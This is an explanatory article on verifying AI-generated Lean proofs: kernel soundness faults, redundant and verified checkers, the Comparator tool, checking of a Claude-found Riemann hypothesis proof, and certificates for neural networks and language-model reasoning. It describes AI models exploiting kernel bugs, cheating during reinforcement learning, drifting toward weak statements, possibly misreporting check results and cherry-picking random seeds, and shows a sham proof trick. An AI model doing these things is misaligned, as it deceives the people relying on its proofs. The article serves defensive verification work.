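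Running extra checkers takes little computing time. The four fastest in the Arena need about five minutes of processor time combined to check Mathlib, compared with 33.7 minutes for the official kernel. Disagreements between checkers take more work, because a person has to find out which program is wrong. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean rejects all 97 invalid proofs but also seven valid ones, including a large test file on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

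Using more than one checker is most useful for catching faults in the layers that proofs about a checker's source code don't cover. Nanoda has its own memory management, so the reference-count fault did not affect it. Likewise, a checker that does not use the GMP arithmetic library would catch a false result caused by a bug in GMP.

### A smaller kernel

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post responding to the Collatz case, Paulson questions how much work Lean's kernel does. He also mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and acknowledges that someone may find a severe new one tomorrow.

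The HOL systems have smaller kernels, with no rule for inductive types. A package outside the kernel constructs each new type from existing ones and proves its induction principle as a theorem. If the package has a bug, the construction fails, because the kernel still checks every step. A missing check on a phantom parameter would therefore inconvenience users but would not allow a proof of False.

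Lean's history supports this approach. Lean 4 added nested types, projections and fast arithmetic to the kernel, and each of these features is connected with at least one of the 2026 faults. Lean 3's kernel, which lacked them, had no reported soundness bugs. But nobody searched it with the AI models of 2026, which might partly explain why no bugs were reported.

People usually object that an HOL kernel is slower, because it normally needs a separate inference for each step, while Lean's kernel can compute directly with a recursor's equations. Breitner's lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds inductive types from a few basic ones, is a compromise. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits of the equality cache. The Arena's ind-models entry takes 36.0 minutes to check Mathlib, 7% longer than the official kernel, so the extra safeguard can add little time.

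Moving inductive types out of the kernel would not have prevented the reference-count fault, because a small kernel in the same runtime is exposed to the same memory errors. But such a kernel would be easier to verify, and developers of independent checkers would have fewer difficult rules to get wrong.

### A verified kernel

Carneiro aims to prove the checker sound for every input. Redundancy does not guarantee this, because an attacker may always find another combination of faults.

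Verification would also give other developers a written set of rules to work from, because proving a kernel correct requires someone to write the rules down separately, including those for nested types. Max and Thomas complain that Lean's type theory is in practice whatever the kernel accepts. Developers of independent checkers could follow the written rules instead of the official code, and would then be less likely to make the same mistakes.

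Most users run the C++ kernel, so a soundness theorem for lean4lean or con-leche protects them only if they also run that checker. Frequent repairs to the C++ kernel don't necessarily make such a theorem obsolete, because most restore the intended rules instead of changing the logic. New features in the logic or in the format of exported proofs would require new soundness proofs.

The faults of July and August also show why the official kernel's approval of con-leche's AI-written soundness proof might not be enough. But the Arena includes an export of con-leche among its valid test files, and both nanoda and lean4lean accept it, so any flaw in the proof would have to be missed by those two programs as well as the official kernel.

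### If every checker accepts a false proof

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether these defences will fail in public. Max wins if, within a year of their essay, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on Lean's forum, and they take 48 hours or more to find that it is flawed. The flaw could be a misleading formal statement or a bug in Lean. Both expect AI models to find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat, but they disagree about how long experts could take to detect a false proof.

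Max expects AI companies to train models on Lean proofs and expects those models to cheat, as models trained by reinforcement learning regularly do. Max wonders whether some of OpenAI's reports began as cheating during training, though Lean's September release notes attribute the reports to adversarial testing.

Thomas, who writes metaprograms for Lean, expects that the kind of code that can attack Lean will also expose the attacks. Lean can print each declaration as ordinary source code and then try to process it again. The malformed type in the Collatz proof fails this test because the elaborator makes the check that the kernel lacked. Investigators can also examine the exported proof as data, without running any of the author's code. To escape detection, an AI system would have to produce a proof that the kernels wrongly accept and that looks normal in every such inspection. Thomas admits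 that this analysis barely covers false proofs that exploit a misleading statement, which no kernel can detect.

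## Checking an AI-made proof from end to end: Comparator and the Riemann hypothesis

A user can be wrong about a result even when the kernel works perfectly, and a misleading statement is just one way this can happen. The kernel only checks whether a given proof establishes a given statement from given definitions and axioms. Someone still has to check that the kernel received the theorem, that the theorem states what was intended, and that the definitions and axioms it relies on are the usual ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

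### Faults outside the kernel

A Lean file can compile without errors even though the kernel never checked the theorem. In May 2025, Lean users discussed proofs by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compiled only because a bug made Lean silently drop the theorem. A program that only looks for error messages would accept such a proof and, in training, reward the model for it. People can also write misleading proofs on purpose, as the security company Trail of Bits did in September 2026 when it published a sham Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, unrelated to Anthropic's genuine formalization.

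The kernel may also receive a different theorem from the one the reader sees. Here is a complete "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis:

```
import Mathlib

variable (h : 0 = 1)
include h

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := absurd h Nat.zero_ne_one
```

The last line seems to state the Riemann hypothesis, but the two lines above it add the assumption 0 = 1 to every theorem that follows. The kernel therefore receives "if 0 = 1, then the Riemann hypothesis holds", which is true and has a one-line proof. In a December post on Lean's forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Jason Rute, a researcher in AI theorem proving, gave inconsistent variables before a theorem as an example of a simple trick, and added that such tricks had been rare so far. An author can also redefine notation so that familiar symbols mean something else, or supply a modified library in which a basic definition keeps its name but has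 different content.

Extra axioms are another risk, because an author can declare the desired result as an axiom and then cite it. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for missing proofs, and it treats each use as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most three names: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (equivalent elements become equal in a quotient). Rute thinks another axiom may be defensible if it isolates an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

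One source of extra axioms is native evaluation, which runs a calculation as compiled code and records the result as an axiom. Lean uses this method for its LRAT checker. The user then has to trust Lean's compiler and any replacement code in the libraries. Programmers can use the label `implemented_by` to attach a fast program to a definition, and Lean doesn't check that the two agree. Suppose a library defines a constant as 0 and attaches a program that returns 1. The kernel can prove that the constant is 0, and native evaluation can "prove" that it is 1, which is a contradiction. Until version 4.28, all such proofs showed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each calculation adds its own axiom, so a reader can see which results came from compiled code. External checkers can't recheck these calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

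The worst attacks use metaprograms, which can run arbitrary code on the user's computer while Lean builds the file. For example, they can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or change other files. The Lean manual describes four levels of checking.

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | Finds errors and gaps in the theorem's own proof | Gaps in earlier lemmas, extra axioms |
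| `#print axioms` | Finds those gaps and axioms | Theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| `lean4checker` | Sends every stored proof through the kernel again | Corrupted compiled files, altered statements |
| Comparator with external checkers | Isolates hostile code and compares the statement with a trusted copy | A fault shared by all the checkers, a flaw in the isolation, a wrong trusted copy |

### How Comparator works

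In May 2025, Rute asked for an officially supported tool to judge proofs from untrusted sources (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Rute wanted the tool to have a specification so that others could write their own versions, including formally verified ones. Rute thought a verified version would only need to add axiom tracing and statement comparison to Lean4Lean.

SafeVerify, an earlier tool, compares a compiled reference file with a compiled submission. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, because a function that loops forever could otherwise satisfy a specification without computing anything. It doesn't detect `implemented_by`, so users who care about that have to search the source code. In December 2025, Nehal Patel posted examples of AI solutions, including some by Claude Opus 4.5, that compiled without any `sorry` but failed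 SafeVerify (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). A failure doesn't prove that the model cheated, since such a tool may reject a correct proof over a trivial difference in the files.

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built Comparator for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains how it works. The user writes a challenge file, which contains the statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof:

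```
import Mathlib

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The untrusted author supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name and a real proof. A short configuration file lists the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. Comparator then takes the following steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, an isolated environment where programs can read the computer's files but can write to hardly anything except the project's build folder.
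2. It exports the compiled challenge, with all the definitions it uses, as plain data.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. Any hostile metaprogram runs at this point, inside the sandbox, when Comparator already has the exported challenge.
4. It compares the two statements and every definition they depend on. For the challenge above, this means the definition of the Riemann hypothesis, the zeta function, the complex numbers, and so on down to the natural numbers. It also compares the basic definitions that have a special meaning for the kernel.
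5. It traces which axioms the solution's proof uses and rejects any that are not on the list.
6. It sends the exported solution through Lean's official kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda.

The sham proof above fails at step 4 because its real statement begins with "if 0 = 1". A dropped theorem fails because the export does not contain it. A proof by native evaluation fails at step 5 unless the user has permitted its axioms.

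Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files because Lean copies them straight into memory and follows the addresses inside them, so a skilled attacker could craft a file that corrupts the program reading it. Comparator instead reads exported files, which have to go through a parser. It also rechecks the proofs in libraries that the user trusts, which makes it slower. A post in the Zulip Chat Archive describes the tool as "completely biased" towards certainty and suggests that a faster version could accept theorems from trusted modules as axioms.

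A challenge can also leave a definition open for the author to fill in, as a Metamath Zero statement file can. Comparator then checks only that the definition has the right name and type and uses permitted axioms. Suppose a challenge requires a statement A, meant to be either "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to A. An author can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. A person or another program therefore has to review every definition of this kind.

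### What Comparator's users must trust

If Comparator accepts a solution, the theorem has the challenge's statement, uses only the permitted axioms, and has a proof that the kernel accepts. This guarantee depends on the following:

- The challenge file, everything it imports, and the project's build settings come from a trusted source.
- Nobody has already built the solution on the same computer outside the sandbox, since the solution's code could have altered the challenge.
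- The sandbox works. It relies on a program called landrun, the operating system and the hardware. The recommended command also guards against a known weakness in landrun, which a later version of Linux is due to fix. A user who gets the compiled solution by another safe route can avoid relying on the sandbox.
- The export program and Comparator's own code are correct.
- The kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, either the official kernel or nanoda must be correct, but not necessarily both.
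- Lean's logic is sound.

A verified kernel would address only the last two items, and only partly if the correctness proof covers just the kernel's source code. The other items concern ordinary software and the user's habits. Building an untrusted proof before running Comparator breaks one of the conditions.

### Rechecking as part of Lean

Lean 4.35, which de Moura announced in October 2026, added a command called `lake check`. It exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel, separated from the rest of Lean. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, which now come with Lean. To guard against faults like the overflowing reference count, another copy of the official kernel runs with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program when memory becomes corrupted.

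A separate command, `lake comparator`, compares statements and accepts the same option. De Moura still wants `lake check` to become easier to use and to accept any kernel the user prefers. Scale is a more serious problem. One Lean project already has over 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion, which the present method cannot handle. Lean would need a compact binary export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

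### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and contains five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

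Checking began within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the results as they came in. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, they stood as follows:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Build all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| Send every module through the official kernel again | All accepted | Finished at about 18:17 |
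| nanoda on the full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison of the five statements with the challenge | All matched | Finished at 21:19 |
| lean4lean, module by module | All accepted | Finished at about 21:55 |
| Official kernel on the full export | No verdict yet | One thread |
| `lake comparator` from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running | – |

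The exported proof is 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. Repeating the Comparator run requires about 100 GB of memory, while con-leche alone needs about 50 GB. The fastest checks therefore need more memory than an ordinary laptop has, but a university department could run them.

Sutherland also checked for faults that can arise outside the kernel. The five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, which rules out missing proofs and native evaluation. All 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The exported challenge was identical to one that another group had published.

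Some checkers could not check the whole proof at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because the proof contains a reflexive inductive type (one with a constructor that takes a function returning elements of the same type), which they did not support. The table uses the development version of con-leche, which did support it. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's normal step limit on long calculations and passed once Sutherland raised it. None of these failures indicated an error in the proof, but they show that a checker that accepts most of Mathlib may still be unable to handle a new AI-written proof.

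The next day, Lean's users and developers certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. To check that the code proves the statement, they wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using both Comparator and con-leche's separate comparison program. As evidence that the proof is valid, they cite checks by the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers in other programming languages. All of these worked from the exported data, so hostile code in the Lean files could not reach them.

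A false proof could have passed only if every one of these programs had a fault that let it through. In con-leche and con-ron, the fault would have to be in a layer that their soundness proofs leave out, because those proofs rule out a simple mistake in the checking algorithm.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, each ran the checks with help from Claude Code, an Anthropic tool based on the same family of models that had found the proof. Rubinstein's separate check finished on November 21 with the same result. An AI agent could misreport a result, which would be another fault outside the kernel. The main protection is that anyone can repeat the work. Both published their logs, and Rubinstein also published the scripts. By the time of the certification, dozens of people had built the code and obtained the same export file.

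Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was harder to check independently. According to Xena, the mathematician whom Anthropic asked to examine the code ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where it compiled. A check run on the proof author's own computer is weaker evidence than one run independently, at least until others repeat it elsewhere.

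### A proof of 76,000 lines

On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running `lake comparator --paranoid` on the compact edition. In a five-hour run, six kernels accepted the proof: two versions of the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Waterloo's computers did not allow the sandbox, so this run lacked Comparator's protection against hostile code, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

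The shorter version is some further evidence against an exploit. If the original proof's 17 million lines had hidden an exploit of a kernel bug, the shorter version would have to rely on that bug or another one. The shorter version is not fully independent, though, because it follows the same argument and came from the same company's models.

Human understanding of the proof lags well behind the machine checking. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. As of November 22, the guide reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, did not prove any of them outright, and relied on the Lean code for some of its inputs. For now, the machine checks are the main reason to believe the theorem, and they support it only if the formal statement means what people think it does.

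### What the formal statement means

Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or −2(n + 1) for some natural number n.

The second condition excludes the zeros of the zeta function at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis does not concern. Without it, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but every function in Mathlib must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a nonzero value there. The condition that s is not 1 is therefore only a precaution.

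All of this assumes that `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. If someone had defined it to be 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros, and a statement about all its zeros would be vacuously true, meaning true only because there are none. Every checker, even a perfect one, would accept the short proof, because the formal statement would be true. A soundness theorem guarantees only that accepted statements hold under their formal definitions, so people must still answer Pollack's question, "What theorem is it?"

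Proving theorems about a definition can still give strong evidence that it is correct. Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, which rules out the constant function 1. It also contains a proof that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function on the rest of the plane has both properties. A reader who accepts Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, infinite sums and derivatives can therefore be sure of the zeta function without studying how Mathlib constructs it.

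It also helps that the statement is older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in the journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* over a year before Alpöge's release. They also used the same body of definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong. According to the certification, unnamed experts in Lean and number theory have also examined the statement carefully.

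The statements about Dirichlet L-functions had less scrutiny. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that they came with the release instead of from Mathlib, and tests them by removing one condition at a time to see which zeros would then be included. Two of them use a strict inequality that excludes genuine zeros, including a whole column with real part 0. This is correct because the generalized hypothesis concerns only zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1. Comparator cannot check whether a statement has its intended meaning. If the challenge file copies a statement from the release, a match shows only that the copy is accurate. Rubinstein's verification page therefore explains why each of the five theorems means what it is supposed to mean.

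Errors that make a statement too strong are less dangerous than errors that make it too weak. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that claims aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but nobody can prove it, and that failure will sooner or later lead someone to the mistake. A statement that is too weak can still be proved, often more easily than expected, so no failure exposes the mistake. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded for accepted proofs, will tend to drift towards weak statements even without intending to deceive.

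For other subjects, just reading the statement is a large task. Mathlib lacks several of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and one attempt to state it in Lean needs over 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter for its statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. The proof is reasonable evidence that the list of groups is complete, since leaving one out would make the theorem false, but it is much weaker evidence against a mistake that narrows the definition of a simple group.

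Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the result that the accompanying paper announces. Xena's author counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. A reader who sees only that the code passed every checker could easily believe that the conjecture itself has a formal proof.

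## Certificates outside mathematics: a neural network's behaviour and a model's written reasoning

The Riemann hypothesis has an exact formal statement, which experts can compare with textbook definitions. Researchers also use certificates for claims about things outside mathematics, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or an argument written in English by a language model. Checking these certificates works in much the same way, but someone must first describe the network or argument formally, and the certificate covers only that description.

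### Certificates for linear constraints

Suppose a program reports that no numbers x and y satisfy all of the constraints x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ 1.5 and y ≥ 1. To check this, we write each constraint with "≤" and add them up:

```
 x + y  ≤   2
-x      ≤  -1.5
    -y  ≤  -1
----------------
     0  ≤  -0.5
```

The variables in the sum cancel and leave a false statement. Any x and y that satisfied all the constraints would make the sum true, so no such x and y exist.

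The certificate is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. Here they are all 1. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, and requires a list of multipliers λ such that λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. No multiplier may be negative, because a negative one would reverse its inequality. When the multiplied constraints are added, the variables must cancel and the right-hand side must be negative. The checker uses each coefficient once, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

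By Farkas's lemma, every unsatisfiable system of this kind has such a certificate. This is harder to prove, but it matters only to whoever writes the solver, as does the fact that every non-bipartite graph has an odd cycle.

### A tree of certificates for a network

Many neural networks alternate weighted sums with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. A verifier for such a network searches for an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output. As with a SAT solver's results, an input it finds is easy to test, but a report that none exists needs a certificate.

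Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one unit f = ReLU(x), and the output y = 2f − x. The forbidden outputs are those of 1.5 or more. In fact, y is just the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. But the ranges of x and f alone do not show this, because f = 1 and x = −1 would give y = 3. The verifier therefore considers two cases:

- The unit is inactive, so x ≤ 0 and f = 0. Then y = −x, which is at most 1.
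- The unit is active, so x ≥ 0 and f = x. Then y = x, which is also at most 1.

Within each case, every constraint is linear, so a Farkas certificate can refute y ≥ 1.5. In the inactive case, for example, adding −y ≤ −1.5, y − 2f + x = 0, twice f ≤ 0, and −x ≤ 1 again gives 0 ≤ −0.5. The complete certificate is a tree with the case split at its root and a list of multipliers at each leaf.

A larger network may need more splits inside each case, and n units can produce up to 2ⁿ leaves. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues describe such proofs as extremely large in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* and look for ways to shrink them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes certifying a smaller, simplified network and proving that it covers everything the original network can do.

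### A verified checker for Marabou

Marabou, a widely used verifier, produces trees of this kind and has its own checker for them. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), that checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds to a fixed number of digits. Rounding could make a sum that is exactly zero come out slightly negative, and the checker would then accept an invalid certificate.

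Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, present a replacement checker with a soundness proof. Imandra is a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same system. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers.

The checker works down from the root of the tree. At each split, it confirms that the network contains the ReLU unit, then works out the new bounds on the variables for each case. At each leaf, it uses the multipliers to form the sum and confirms that the variables cancel and the remaining constant is negative. The checker must confirm that the unit exists because the two cases, "x ≤ 0 and f = 0" and "x ≥ 0 and f = x", cover every possibility only if f is ReLU(x). Without this check, a certificate could split on a unit that isn't in the network and refute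 both cases while real solutions lay outside them.

The theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, no assignment of numbers satisfies the original constraints. The proof is by induction on the tree, using the argument about the sum at each leaf and showing at each split that any solution must belong to one of the two cases. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the result the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

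Desmartin and colleagues tested it on two networks, one that predicts collisions between vehicles and one that steers a robot. The times are averages per certificate.

| | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou finds the answer | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

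Both checkers accepted every certificate. The verified checker took more than four times as long as Marabou needed to find the answer, whereas cake_lpr checked its largest certificate in about a seventh of the solving time. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the slowness comes partly from exact arithmetic and partly from their use of lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search.

Speed is one obstacle to checking larger networks, and the incomplete soundness proof is another. Marabou normally avoids many splits by deducing tighter bounds from the ReLU units. The Imandra checker can process these deductions, but its soundness proof does not yet cover them, so Desmartin and colleagues switched them off for the test. They also left out certificates of 5 MB or more. Today's language models have billions of parameters, and these results give no evidence that the method could certify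 one.

The theorem starts from a list of constraints, so users still have to trust the program that translated the network and the safety requirement into those constraints. They also have to trust Imandra and the software it depends on. Desmartin and colleagues plan to verify the translation too.

### Exact fractions and a network that rounds

Exact arithmetic in the checker removes one source of error, but the network still rounds its numbers when it runs. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ is 0 because the 1 is rounded away, while (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 is 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a particular machine adds its numbers.

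Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack by building networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and behave differently as a result. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A certificate about exact numbers can't rule out this attack in a network from an untrusted supplier. This limit also applies to the checkers in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), which use exact fractions to check certificates from any solver.

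A certificate could instead include a proved limit on the rounding error. If the exact output is at most 1 and rounding changes it by at most 0.001, the machine's output is at most 1.001. But the limit must hold for the order of operations the machine uses, and Szász and colleagues argue that covering real deployments takes far more computation.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) includes rounding in the formal description. It defines neural networks in Lean, along with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The model makes it possible to prove theorems about rounded calculations, but it is very slow. One stage of training a small controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the model.

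They also checked 30 safety questions about networks that recognise handwritten digits. The simplest method, which tracks only the range of each number, settled none of them. (On the toy network above, it would allow outputs up to 3.) A method that also tracks how each number depends on earlier ones settled 6, while an untrusted outside solver reported 13 as safe. George and colleagues call the 6 results "Lean-verified", but for speed the Lean programs used the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot check. The results therefore depend on Lean's compiler and runtime, like other proofs by native evaluation.

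George and colleagues also point out that the network engineers analyse may not be the one they run. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a common file format and convert it again for the verifier. If a conversion changes how the network pads an image, for instance, the certificate applies to a different network from the one in use. TorchLean uses a single formal description of the network for both running and checking it, but the proofs don't cover fast graphics-card code.

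### Reasoning in typed steps

A language model's written argument is harder to check than a network's output range, because prose has no fixed rules. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) has the model write a structured outline instead. Each step has a goal, the facts it relies on, and one of four types: rewrite, case split, induction or contradiction. The model can leave parts unproved as "holes", each labelled with the formula that still needs a proof.

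Suppose the goal is |x| ≥ x for every whole number x, and the model writes a case split on x ≥ 0. The kernel turns this step into two obligations, to prove |x| ≥ x when x ≥ 0 and when x < 0. For the second, the model might add a step that rewrites |x| as −x. The kernel then requires a proof that |x| = −x when x < 0 and a proof of the new goal, −x ≥ x, in the same case.

The kernel has its own rules for basic logic, equality and quantifiers. It can pass other obligations to outside solvers and automated theorem provers, but they must return a certificate, which a separate trusted program checks. For −x ≥ x, a Farkas certificate would be enough. If the goal were false, x ≤ −1 and −2x ≤ −1 would both hold, and adding twice the first to the second gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −3.

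When an obligation fails, the kernel reports the step and the cause, such as a missing lemma or an invalid rewrite. The model then revises only that step, and the kernel reuses its earlier results for the others. The kernel accepts the theorem once no holes or obligations remain.

Kommuru and colleagues report that the system solved 92.21% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, compared with 88.93% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes ordinary Lean proofs. On ProofNet, the scores were 44.62% and 37.10%. The researchers did not test the same language model with and without the outline format, so it is unclear how much the format contributed. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with formal checkers, cites a 2025 system that reached 95.08% on miniF2F with Lean proofs.

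Kommuru and colleagues do not prove that their kernel is sound. They keep the trusted part small, but it still includes the kernel, the certificate checker, the proof storage and the code that translates obligations for the solvers. They describe such translation as a common source of subtle errors. The benchmark problems are also written in Lean, and they do not explain how they convert these statements into their own, much simpler logic. A faulty conversion could replace a problem with an easier one.

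A model can write a similar outline in Lean, with `sorry` for each hole, and Lean has several independent checkers. ProofSketcher's main advantage is therefore its specific error reports, which a tool built on Lean could also provide.

### Premises from ordinary language

A kernel certifies only that a conclusion follows from its premises. In a competition problem, the premises are part of the formal statement. When a model reasons about a contract or a medical guideline, the premises have to be extracted from the text, usually by the model.

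Suppose a lease requires notice "within 30 days" of some event, and the tenant gives notice on day 35. If the model takes "days" to mean calendar days, it can prove the notice is late. If it takes "days" to mean working days, it counts only 25 and can prove the notice is on time. A perfect checker accepts both proofs. This is the statement gap again, but here there is no equivalent of Mathlib, whose definitions many people have already examined.

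Premises can also contradict one another, particularly if a model extracts dozens of them from a long document. Every conclusion then has a valid proof. A partial safeguard is to use a solver to find an example in which all the premises hold. Such an example is an easily checked certificate that the premises are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are true or that the model has included every exception.

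Alternatively, a second language model can judge whether the formal premises match the text. *Position* argues that this makes the guarantee probabilistic, because even strong learned judges wrongly accept more than 1% of cases. The paper still supports translation by language models, provided that a sound checker examines the result. With this arrangement, a lawyer can read a short list of premises and object to "calendar days" without following the proof.

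### Certificates about physical systems

The same approach can apply to machines in the physical world. For example, a neural network might control a valve that adds between 0 and 1 unit of water each minute to a tank that loses a tenth of its contents in the same time. The tank starts with at most 10 units and overflows above 12. An AI system proposes the certificate "the level never exceeds 10". The checker confirms that the starting level is within this limit, that a level of at most 10 will be at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 a minute later, and that 10 is below the overflow level. This proves that the tank never overflows, whatever the network does with the valve.

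For more complicated systems, the certificate is a function of the system's state. A Lyapunov function, for example, acts like a measure of energy that keeps falling until the system settles. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes proofs of this kind as a set of conditions plus a function that satisfies them.

In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate. The developers proved in Lean that the conditions for each task imply the desired property. The system accepts a proposal only if a solver or a Lean proof confirms every condition, and the model cannot weaken the conditions. Where the system relies on a solver's result, the solver is part of the trusted base unless something checks that result.

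### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme to apply these methods on a much larger scale. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system control something like a power grid only with a proof that the system was safe enough. Experts, with help from AI, would write a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings, along with a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. An AI system would then search for a proof that the controller meets the specification and submit it as a certificate.

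Dalrymple wanted a checker "that is itself formally verified". AI systems would submit certificates to it until a proof succeeded, and it would return counterexamples or useful error messages for failed attempts. The proof language would combine as many kinds of certificate as possible, including solver certificates and several kinds for systems with random behaviour.

He also considered records of randomised calculations, which would give estimates instead of strict proofs. The checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a public source. Otherwise, an AI system could try many sets and submit only the most favourable result.

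In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work, in which a dedicated team would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved £18 million to the tools for modelling, proving and checking, and widened their purpose to include software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power and water systems.

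Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the tools in training, because a proof has to cover every case, which makes it harder to fake than a program that only has to pass some tests. The kernel faults of 2026 show that proofs can still be faked.

Ammann's new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026, calls for a checker that stays "small and trusted", but it does not repeat the requirement of formal verification. It emphasizes speed more. Many AI agents would work in parallel on a shared database of models and proofs, and the database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. The checker would run close to the language model, perhaps on the same machines, so agents would not have to wait for it.

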